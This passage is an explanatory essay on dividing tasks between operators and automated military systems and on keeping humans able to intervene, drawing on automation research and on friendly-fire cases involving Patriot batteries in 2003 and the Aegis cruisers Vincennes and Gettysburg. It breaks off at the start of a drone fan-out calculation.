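# Adjusting autonomy in military systems while keeping humans able to intervene

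## What it means to adjust autonomy and to stay able to intervene

Adjusting autonomy in a military system means dividing each task between a machine and a person, and changing that division when conditions change. Armed forces automate because people cannot do all the work in the time available. An air defence crew has too little time to work out by hand how to intercept a ballistic missile, and one operator cannot steer a dozen drones at once. But handing this work to machines can leave the person in charge unable to understand, stop or correct what the system does.

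In the two Gulf wars, crews of the American Patriot air defence missile system ran it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in what *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) calls a fully automatic, operator-monitored mode, in which the computer conducted the engagement while soldiers watched their consoles. The three US Army researchers report that Patriot engaged the missiles successfully. It also fired on friendly aircraft, particularly in the 2003 war, after misclassifying their tracks. The researchers still see no way back to manual operation, because threats now approach too fast and the air battle is too complex for unaided crews.

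Designers therefore face a trade-off. Each task that moves to the machine lowers the operator's workload, meaning the share of a person's attention and time that the task takes up. But it also gives the operator one less reason to follow events closely, and often less time to object. The operator's job becomes supervisory control, which means setting goals, watching machines carry out the task, and stepping in when needed. Stepping in effectively requires freedom of intervention, the practical ability to stop, change or take over what a system is doing before the effect is irreversible, and an operator can have very little of it even when the system has a stop button.

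### Autonomy, calibration and trust

Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about what autonomy is. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen compares several definitions and finds that they classify the same machine differently. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, automatic guns from the 1970s that defend ships against incoming missiles, meet that definition even though they contain no AI. They do not meet the stricter definition of the human-factors researcher David Kaber, who requires a system to sustain itself in its environment, work without help and govern itself, which includes setting its own goals.

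Schraagen's solution is to treat all existing weapons as having "bounded autonomy", meaning that they act within limits people set beforehand through target parameters, mission planning and legal constraints. This fairly describes how armed forces use such weapons, but it places most of the human control before activation, while freedom of intervention concerns what happens afterwards. A loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area looking for a type of target) may have tight limits on where and what it attacks even though its operator has no way to call it off.

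The phrase "calibrated autonomy" has no standard definition either, but it can be taken to mean a level of automation that suits the function, the conditions and the operator's ability to intervene. "Calibrated trust" is a better-established term, and means that a person's reliance on a system matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. Someone who over-trusts a system relies on it more than its reliability justifies and misses its errors. Under-trust leads to unnecessary checking, extra work and worse overall performance, according to Herrmann (2026) in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*.

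Trust is hard to calibrate because it depends on more than a system's reliability. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study from the office of its chief scientist, lists other influences, including time pressure, competing tasks and the operator's confidence in doing the job unaided. Operators lose trust quickly after a failure and regain it slowly. Operators who misjudge the system will also tend to choose badly when they set the level of automation themselves.

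### Ten levels and four stages

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of automation in 1978. The table paraphrases the version that Hawley and colleagues adapted from Sheridan's later work, and the right column shows what each level implies for the operator.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The whole task |
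| 2 | Lists every possible action | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Recommends one action | Judging the recommendation, then acting |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the operator approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Acts unless the operator vetoes in a set time | Vetoing |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reacting afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Knowing when to ask |
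| 9 | Acts, and reports if it so decides | Reacting, if a report comes |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Levels 5 and 6 matter most for weapons. Level 5 is management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. Level 6 is management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. Both can show the operator the same target and the same recommendation, but if the operator doesn't respond because they are busy, confused or cut off, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system goes ahead. From level 7 upwards, the operator hears of an action only once it has begun, so they can intervene only if the action is slow enough to halt or can be undone.

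A single number for a whole system's autonomy doesn't show how automation differs between its tasks. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In air defence these correspond roughly to detecting an object, working out what it is, choosing whether and how to engage it, and firing.

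THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, has different levels of automation at different stages. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) rates its automation as relatively high for the first three stages and low for the fourth. The machine finds the threat, assesses it and selects a response, and a human controls the execution.

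The stage at which a machine helps affects what happens when the machine is wrong. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and pick a friendly unit to engage it. One aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances, without recommending one. Three others ranked the pairings and showed the full list, the top three, or only the best one. The aid was right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

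Correct advice improved accuracy, most of all when the aid named a single best choice. Advice on the decision also made participants significantly faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply under all three forms of decision help, but not under the plain list. The drop was more pronounced with the 80 percent aid than with the 60 percent one, which the authors attributed to over-reliance, since people look less for errors when errors are rare. An earlier air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury also found that wrong advice did more harm as a recommendation than as information about the target.

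This is one form of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, or missing what it fails to report. Parasuraman and Riley had called the underlying over-reliance "misuse" and named two results, monitoring failures and biased decisions.

From such results, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate the first two stages heavily, but should automate decisions about lethality or safety only moderately and leave the final choice to a person. THAAD follows only part of that advice, because it leaves the last step to a human but automates the selection before it. The person meant to act as a safeguard has therefore already seen the machine's answer. In the experiment, participants in that position did badly when the answer was wrong. The simulation made errors deliberately frequent, so it cannot show how often a trained THAAD crew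 would make the same mistake, but it does suggest that human control of the firing step is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

### The case against fixed levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many studies of such levels and judged them counter-productive because they focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. The levels also implied that a vehicle could run at one level for an entire mission. In practice, a vehicle performs several functions at once, and each may divide the work between human and computer differently. A drone can follow its route without help while one person directs its camera and another decides whether to strike.

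The board proposed replacing levels of autonomy with questions about who performs each mental function, at which rank of command and in which phase of the mission, and what each improvement makes worse elsewhere. For example, a plan that is optimal for the expected situation may be brittle in an unexpected one.

Most of this criticism applies to giving a whole vehicle a single level, or to roadmaps that treat level 10 as the goal. The Defense Science Board itself accepted that Sheridan meant the levels to describe the state of human-machine interaction at a given moment, and the criticism does not apply to that use. Three years later the U.S. Air Force still used levels, but assigned them to individual functions and expected them to change with the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning raise a different objection, agreeing with Kaber that models of automation based on human information processing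 may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, in which case predictions differ from real-life observations. If so, a level would describe the role the designer gave the operator, but not whether the operator can perform it.

The level of automation can also change during a mission. In adaptable automation the operator changes it, as when a Patriot operator switches from semi-automatic to automatic for a missile attack. In adaptive automation the system changes it, for example when it infers that the operator is overloaded. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list possible triggers: a critical event in the mission, a model of the operator, or live measurements of the operator's performance or physiology.

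An adaptable system requires the operator to decide about automation when they may be busiest. An adaptive system makes that decision itself but may change roles unexpectedly, and Billings and Woods objected in 1994 that this could make a system less predictable. Experiments with operators controlling several vehicles have measured how adaptive automation affects performance, workload and situation awareness, rather than predictability. The U.S. Air Force would leave most such choices to its airmen and let the machine take over on its own only in limited cases, such as very short timelines or imminent loss of life.

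### Why an operator who only watches is slow to take over

Someone who must step in needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Hawley and colleagues take this definition from Mica Endsley. An air defence operator might see a track on the screen, recognise it as a friendly fighter coming home, and foresee that the system is about to engage it. The operator can tell that a veto is urgent only by foreseeing the engagement, and that requires some understanding of the system as well as of what is happening in the air.

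Operators who supervise automation tend to lose this awareness, which specialists call being "out of the loop". They are slow to detect that something has gone wrong and slow to diagnose it well enough to act. The U.S. Air Force gives three causes. Displays often leave out needed information or give little feedback on what the system is doing. People are also poor at monitoring, and their vigilance declines after as little as 30 minutes. Finally, people process information more passively when they watch a task than when they perform it.

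Attention and training do not guarantee that people will understand an automated system. Pilots have misread what their automation was doing even while paying attention to it, and highly trained pilots have not understood every mode of their navigation and guidance systems. Automation in aviation has also often reduced workload during the quiet part of a flight and increased it around take-off and landing, when pilots had the least attention to spare.

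Schraagen cites what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the better the automation, the less likely people are to be able to take over when they must. Long spells out of the loop also erode the skills that taking over requires, and operators of a system that rarely fails have few real occasions to practice them.

The experimental evidence only partly supports this account. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a laboratory study of a dynamic control task, found that people benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, provided that everything worked. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered worse, which fits the out-of-the-loop explanation. But the study also found lower workload and higher situation awareness when the machine selected among options, whereas the U.S. Air Force associates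 automated decision-making with higher workload and poorer awareness. This disagreement, which may come from differences between the tasks, is a reason to measure operators' awareness on the actual system instead of inferring it from the level of automation.

A decision aid can avoid part of the bias by waiting until the person has chosen and then pointing out problems with the choice. The U.S. Air Force reports that aids of this kind work much better than those that recommend first, because the operator forms a judgement before seeing the machine's. The method requires time for a human decision and then a review, which a staff planning a strike may have but a crew under missile attack may not.

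### Six conditions for intervention

The claim that a human can intervene is testable once it is broken into specific requirements, and two accounts of human control supply several. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, use a definition from Boardman and Butcher that requires people to be able to make informed choices in adequate time. They add that the choices must affect the outcome, a requirement that a design fails if it lets an algorithm overrule a human correction. Herrmann says the interface should show users the relevant part of an automated process and the steps they could take, and give them controls that are quick and robust to use.

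The list of six below is a synthesis of that work with the research on workload, and is not an established standard.

| Condition | What a test would check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | May this operator stop the action without asking anyone else, and does the system obey? | Liu and Xu, on choices that take effect; the question of permission is an addition |
| Information | Can the operator tell what the system is about to do, and why, from the display? | Herrmann; Liu and Xu |
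| Time | Can a correct intervention arrive before the last moment at which it works? | Liu and Xu; the inequality below is an addition |
| Spare attention | Can the operator still do it while handling the other tasks of a realistic shift? | Inference from the workload research |
| A working control or link | Does the command reach the machine, including under jamming? | Herrmann, on controls; the link is an addition |
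| A safe alternative | Is the state after the intervention safer than letting the action continue? | Inference |

All six conditions have to hold at once. A clear display does not help an operator who must telephone a superior for permission, and an operator with full authority cannot use it if the link is jammed. These conditions concern the practical ability to intervene, which is separate from the legal duties that military directives impose.

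The last condition is easy to overlook because civilian examples often meet it without special effort. Herrmann illustrates intervention with a driver who halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while small children pass and then lets it resume. A stationary car is generally safe. But an aircraft cannot halt in the air, and an air defence battery that stops firing may let a missile through. For such systems, the value of stopping depends on the fallback behaviour, which is what the system does when it gets no human input or loses its link. It might wait, return, abort or continue.

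The time condition can be written as an inequality:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + link delay ≤ time budget

The time budget starts when the system shows what it is about to do and ends at the last moment the action can be stopped. Link delay includes both the time the picture takes to reach the operator and the time the command takes to travel back.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a system displays an alert 12 seconds before it fires a missile that nobody can recall. The operator needs 3 seconds to notice the alert, 5 to understand it, 2 to decide and 1 to press the control, and the link adds half a second. The total is 11.5 seconds, so a veto arrives in time. If another alert occupies the operator for the first 4 seconds, the total rises to 15.5 seconds and the veto arrives too late, even though the display, the control and the operator's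 authority have not changed. A test that presents one alert at a time, or reports only the average response time, would not reveal this failure.

If the operator misses the deadline under management by exception, the system carries out an action that the operator might have stopped. Under management by consent, the system does not act and the engagement is missed, which in missile defence can also lead to deaths. Designers can give the operator more time by making the system show its intention earlier, or reduce the time the operator needs with better displays and fewer simultaneous tasks.

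They can also shorten it by giving the operator a single recommendation to accept, but response time alone is then a misleading measure, because an operator who approves without understanding cuts the second term to almost nothing and easily meets the deadline. A sound test therefore has to include cases in which the machine is wrong and count how many the operator stops in time.

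## Patriot and Aegis: air defence with seconds to decide

Air defence crews have less time to decide than almost anyone else in the armed forces. The US Army's Patriot batteries and the US Navy's Aegis warships, whose combat system links radar, computers and missiles, can both run an engagement automatically from detection to launch. Crews of both have shot down aircraft that posed no threat. In each case someone had the authority to prevent the launch but lacked the time, information or skill to use that authority well.

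### How long a ship's crew has

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile flying just above the waves until the missile comes over the horizon. The distance at which that happens depends on the height of the radar and the height of the missile, both in metres:

detection range in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

With the radar 20 metres up and the missile at 5 metres, the range is about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, reaches the ship about 92 seconds later. At 850 metres per second it takes about 32 seconds.

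The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because the radar has to establish a track and the interceptor has to reach the missile while it is still at a safe distance. The table uses a tracking time of 10 seconds, an interception distance of at least 5 km from the ship, and an average interceptor speed of 1,000 metres per second. These are round numbers for illustration, and the real ones differ between ships and missiles.

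| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 32 s |
| From the horizon to 5 km away | 75 s | 27 s |
| After subtracting the interceptor's flight (5 s) | 70 s | 22 s |
| After subtracting tracking (10 s) | 60 s | 12 s |

A crew has to notice the threat, understand it, decide and press the control within the time shown in the last row. Tom Sharpe, a former Royal Navy commander, estimated that crews in the Red Sea may have less than 20 seconds to decide, according to Forces News. His estimate lies between the two results.

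The crew may also not have time for a second attempt. Suppose they want to fire once, take 5 seconds to see whether the interceptor hit, and fire again if it missed. Against the slower missile, they have a little under 50 seconds to decide on the first shot. Against the faster one, they would have to launch 3 seconds after the missile appeared, before the radar had established a track, so they must instead fire several interceptors at once or rely on the ship's close-range guns.

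A radar on an aircraft gives a ship's crew more time to respond because its horizon is much further away than that of the ship's own radar. If it detects a missile 100 km from the ship flying at 300 metres per second, the crew has more than five minutes. The crew loses the extra time if the aircraft's radar fails.

All these deadlines apply only if the track is a missile. If it is a friendly aircraft, waiting does no harm and may reveal the mistake, but the crew has to decide whether to wait before they know which it is.

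### Patriot's two modes

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the US Army came to rely on Patriot's automation. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the system in the late 1970s. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only when an operator authorises it (management by consent), and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). In either mode, an operator can still abort the interceptor in flight for a few seconds after launch.

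Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where a high tolerance for error made sense. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace shared with friendly aircraft, and has far more chances to misidentify something. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement once it was under way.

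When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engaging a ballistic missile was too fast and complex for an operator to take part in each step. Crews reported some close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the system after the war. In 1992 Hawley wrote the first version of his paper on the risks of automation in air defence. He urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious about the automatic mode, but by his account this had no effect.

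### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. As the aircraft began descending towards its base, its flight profile matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. Those criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile in the world rather than those Iraq was known to have.

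The battery then queried the aircraft through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a radio signal, but received no answer. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's was not, most likely because of a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry judged that this had made the accident more likely.

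The crew's screen now showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did.

A minute was enough time for the crew to fire, but they had few ways to check the computer's answer. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they saw less of the surrounding air traffic. The inquiry thought a wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

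Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft too, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and included little on false alarms.

The inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the route that planners had given returning aircraft without allowing for the Patriot batteries. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's separate investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British agreed that the crew had followed them. Under both the software's criteria and the rules, a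 matching flight path and a missing IFF reply were enough evidence to fire, although a missing reply can equally mean a broken transponder.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley reports that they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

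On 2 April, this safeguard led directly to a launch. Radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries under him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

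Standby was supposed to give people the final say, but it worked only if the person giving the order remembered that, in automatic mode, an order to go to "ready" was also an order to fire. In Hawley's view, the tactical director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. He therefore did not realise that his order would cause a launch, and had no chance to veto it.

The last opportunity to intervene came after launch. An Army board decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the interceptor, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias. He doubted that even the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

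### Why Patriot crews trusted the system

Despite these losses, the Defense Science Board (2005) called Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But two of Patriot's eleven total engagements, nearly one in five, hit friendly aircraft.

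Even a very accurate system can produce such a result when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine missiles. Suppose the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. Its record of tracking thousands of aircraft correctly would give a crew good reason to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust its missile warnings.

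The board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. The air defence systems had no common picture of the sky, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would call for this design, but thought it a poor match for a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training.

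Hawley's work suggests that training is the hardest of these to fix. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded at the Army's air defence centre, asked how a crew could become vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army Research Laboratory's review, which Hawley led, found that the Army had prepared its crews badly for that minute. After 1991 it had reduced its crews' experience and training. Its courses focused on certifying people for duty through rote drills, which gave them little practice in judging an unclear track.

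Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever controls the crew has. He had predicted trouble a decade earlier, so he has an interest in showing he was right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training crews to trust Patriot, so his account is not the only evidence for the finding.

The Army later changed Patriot's chain of command to add oversight, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. As of 2017, Hawley still thought the training courses were too short. Personnel rotations also moved people out of their posts before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script.

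Restoring human control can also go too far. After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each launch then needed specific approval from an Air Force controller, who was too far from the battery to give it in the time a ballistic missile attack often leaves. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the arrangement was never tested.

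### How Aegis commanders set the automation

On an Aegis ship, the commanding officer can make many of the decisions before an attack starts. Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes the arrangement in *Army of None*. The crew programs rules, called doctrine statements, that specify how the system should treat tracks based on characteristics such as speed, altitude, direction and IFF response. The commander chooses which rules to activate for the mission and the threat.

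The commander also chooses how much of an engagement the system carries out. In manual mode, people direct the engagement. Two intermediate modes, semi-automatic and Auto SM (for the ship's Standard Missiles), automate more steps but still require a person to act before a launch. The system fires on its own only in Auto-Special mode, at tracks that match an active rule, while the crew watches and can intervene. A key-operated switch can also block every launch.

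In a hypothetical case, a captain expecting sea-skimming missiles from the east might allow automatic fire only at tracks that come from that side, fly below 50 metres, exceed 250 metres per second and give no friendly IFF reply. Firing at any other track would still need human approval. Patriot's automatic mode in 2003 gave its crews far less room to make such distinctions.

Preset rules let people deliberate while they still have time. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes formalising this with an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would work through a system's likely actions in slowed-down simulations, then authorise some of them before deployment. Devitt sees this as a way to keep people responsible for systems that act too quickly to follow.

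But a commander who authorises a rule in advance is relying on the information the rule will later use. The invented rule above protects a low-flying friendly aircraft only if the aircraft's IFF reply reaches the ship and the ship's computer processes it correctly. The commander therefore needs to check the IFF equipment as well as the rule.

### Vincennes: correct data, wrong conclusion

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the Navy compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis recorded.

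The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian IFF code, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending and gaining speed as it approached. One operator had picked up a military IFF code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, and associated it with the airliner. Once the crew expected an F-14 attack, they interpreted later information to fit. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and Captain Will Rogers authorised the launch of two missiles. He decided to fire just under four minutes after first learning of a possible threat.

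That is far longer than the 12 or 60 seconds in the calculation above, and longer than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had. The extra time did not help, because the crew spent it reinforcing an early mistake while also fighting a surface battle.

Aegis had the correct altitude throughout, but its large tactical screens did not show it. An officer had to read it off a small numerical display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The Navy could have added an arrow showing "climbing" or "descending", which might have helped the captain more than another minute to decide. The display is therefore part of the explanation, along with the crew's actions. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in buying and developing military software contribute to accidents, uses Vincennes as one of its four cases, alongside the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

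### Gettysburg: a friendly jet mistaken for a missile

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Gettysburg was protecting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, whose aircraft had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The Navy published its investigation a year later, with heavy redactions.

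Gettysburg directed the carrier group's air defence, but its crew had little experience working with the group. The ship had operated with the others on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), and a shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The crew did not help plan the strikes, and people in the combat information center, the room from which they directed the ship in combat, did not understand when or how the aircraft would return.

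Several sources of information then failed at about the same time, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts:

- A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, which forced the crew to reduce their radar coverage until shortly before the launches.
- The E-2D Hawkeye, the radar aircraft overhead, had problems with its own radar.
- The cruiser's IFF system was faulty, and the people on watch did not know it.
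- Link 16, the data link through which aircraft and ships share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks.

A new watch was also taking over. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, so when the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown, the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship fired two missiles at two F/A-18s between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT on 21 December (already 22 December in the Red Sea). The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship's crew had also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire on it. A call came over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, who was overseeing the fight for the carrier group, gave no order to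 cease or hold fire for almost five minutes.

Investigators put most of the blame on the cruiser's commanding officer. They found that he had low situation awareness and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also found that people at several levels had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Washington Times (2025) reported that investigators cited "multiple data points" that should have marked the aircraft as friendly.

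The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names three causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision firmly enough. It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures had contributed, although its own account includes the IFF and radar malfunctions. The equipment seems to have mattered a good deal, since the Navy later spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and an officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet.

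Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in early 2025. He relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its findings, so his details are less certain than the official ones. By his account, one operator on the cruiser had received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar track. When the radar detected the jet again, the crew labelled it a hostile missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act on it.

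Eyer also explains that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before each missile launch and blocks the launch if a valid friendly reply comes back. That check should have saved the aircraft, but he says a software fault was delaying some replies and nobody had told the ship's crew. If he is right, the safeguard could fail without the crew knowing, much as the Tornado's transponder could fail without a cockpit warning.

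The Navy supervises its ships' captains through what Eyer calls "command by negation". The cruiser's captain can act without asking, but the admiral or the battle watch captain can overrule him. This is management by exception applied to people, and like a veto over a machine, it works only if the supervisor acts in time. In this case the supervisor gave no order in almost five minutes, while the two launches took about one minute.

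### Is Aegis practice safer?

In Army of None, Scharre contrasts the two communities. The Aegis officers he met treated automation as a way to carry out the captain's intentions, whereas the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the machine. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because a captain who has chosen the rules and the mode, and who sits in the same room as the operators, is less likely to make the mistake that killed Lieutenant White. The launch that killed him happened because a person at battalion headquarters did not have the batteries' mode in mind.

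The Vincennes and Gettysburg cases fit the claim less well. In both, the captain himself decided to fire, so the failure did not lie in the choice of automatic mode. Both captains acted on a false picture of the air around them, which their crews did not correct. Setting the automation carefully can prevent unintended launches, but it does much less to prevent an intended launch at the wrong target.

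Some of Gettysburg's problems closely resemble Patriot's. Gettysburg's crew had too little relevant training and trusted the equipment too much, and IFF failed. The commander's control over the settings did not protect against software faults he did not know about.

The accident counts are also not enough to judge which system is safer. Aegis has had serious use. More than 30 US surface warships took part in sustained combat operations, according to the officer who spoke to The War Zone, and Air Force Times reports over 200 Houthi attempts to engage Navy ships and aircraft from October 2023. One friendly aircraft lost is a small number for that much combat. But a fair comparison with Patriot would need the number of friendly aircraft that each system tracked, how often it misclassified them, and how often a crew caught the error. Patriot crews in 2003 also worked under some of the busiest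 air traffic of the war, with few ways to identify the aircraft.

### The case for full automation

The strongest reason to let these systems fire by themselves is the saturation attack, in which an enemy launches more missiles than a crew can handle one at a time. Suppose six missiles flying at 300 metres per second come over the horizon together, and the crew needs 15 seconds to judge each one. They have the 60 seconds shown in the table, enough to approve four engagements, so two missiles get through. At 850 metres per second they have 12 seconds and cannot properly judge even one. Under management by exception, the system would engage all six missiles in either case. The crew could still review some of the slower missiles first, but it would not have time to use its veto properly on the rest.

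Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts this argument. He warns that operators who distrust the automation and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed in a large ballistic missile attack. Cowen and Williams (2021) take a similar position in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*. They prefer management by consent because it keeps the operator engaged and reduces automation bias, but they make an exception when almost no time is left.

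The risk of full automation depends on what else is in the air. If no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby, there is little the system could hit by mistake. In 2003, with thousands of friendly sorties for every enemy missile, the same setting was much more dangerous. This difference favours narrow rules for automatic fire that the crew can switch on and off, and the Defense Science Board's proposal for protected corridors through which friendly aircraft can return would help make such rules possible. The danger to friendly aircraft also favours making automatic fire depend on the condition of the equipment, so that if IFF or the data link fails, the system returns the decision to a person and reports why.

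That last measure also carries a risk, because an enemy can attack while friendly aircraft are returning or after the equipment has failed. The crew then has to choose between firing at unidentified tracks and holding fire against possible missiles. Gettysburg's crew was in roughly that position. By Eyer's account, the carrier group had fought off drones and cruise missiles within the previous hour, and the cruiser's crew was relying on IFF equipment that they wrongly believed was working.

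## One operator and many vehicles: Tomahawk simulations and the DARPA swarm trials

An air defence crew runs out of time overseeing one weapon system, whereas someone supervising a dozen drones may have minutes for each but can't watch the other eleven while dealing with one. Armed forces want one person to supervise many drones because drones tie up a lot of people. The Predator and the Shadow, two American drones, each needed a crew of two when Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed the research in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007). The Pentagon wanted to reverse that ratio, so that one person could control several drones. Researchers call the number of vehicles one operator can supervise at once the fan-out.

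### Calculating fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive fan-out from two times. Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right. Suppose these are 120 seconds and 20 seconds. Each vehicle takes 20 seconds of attention in every 140, or one-seventh of the operator's time, so the operator can handle seven:

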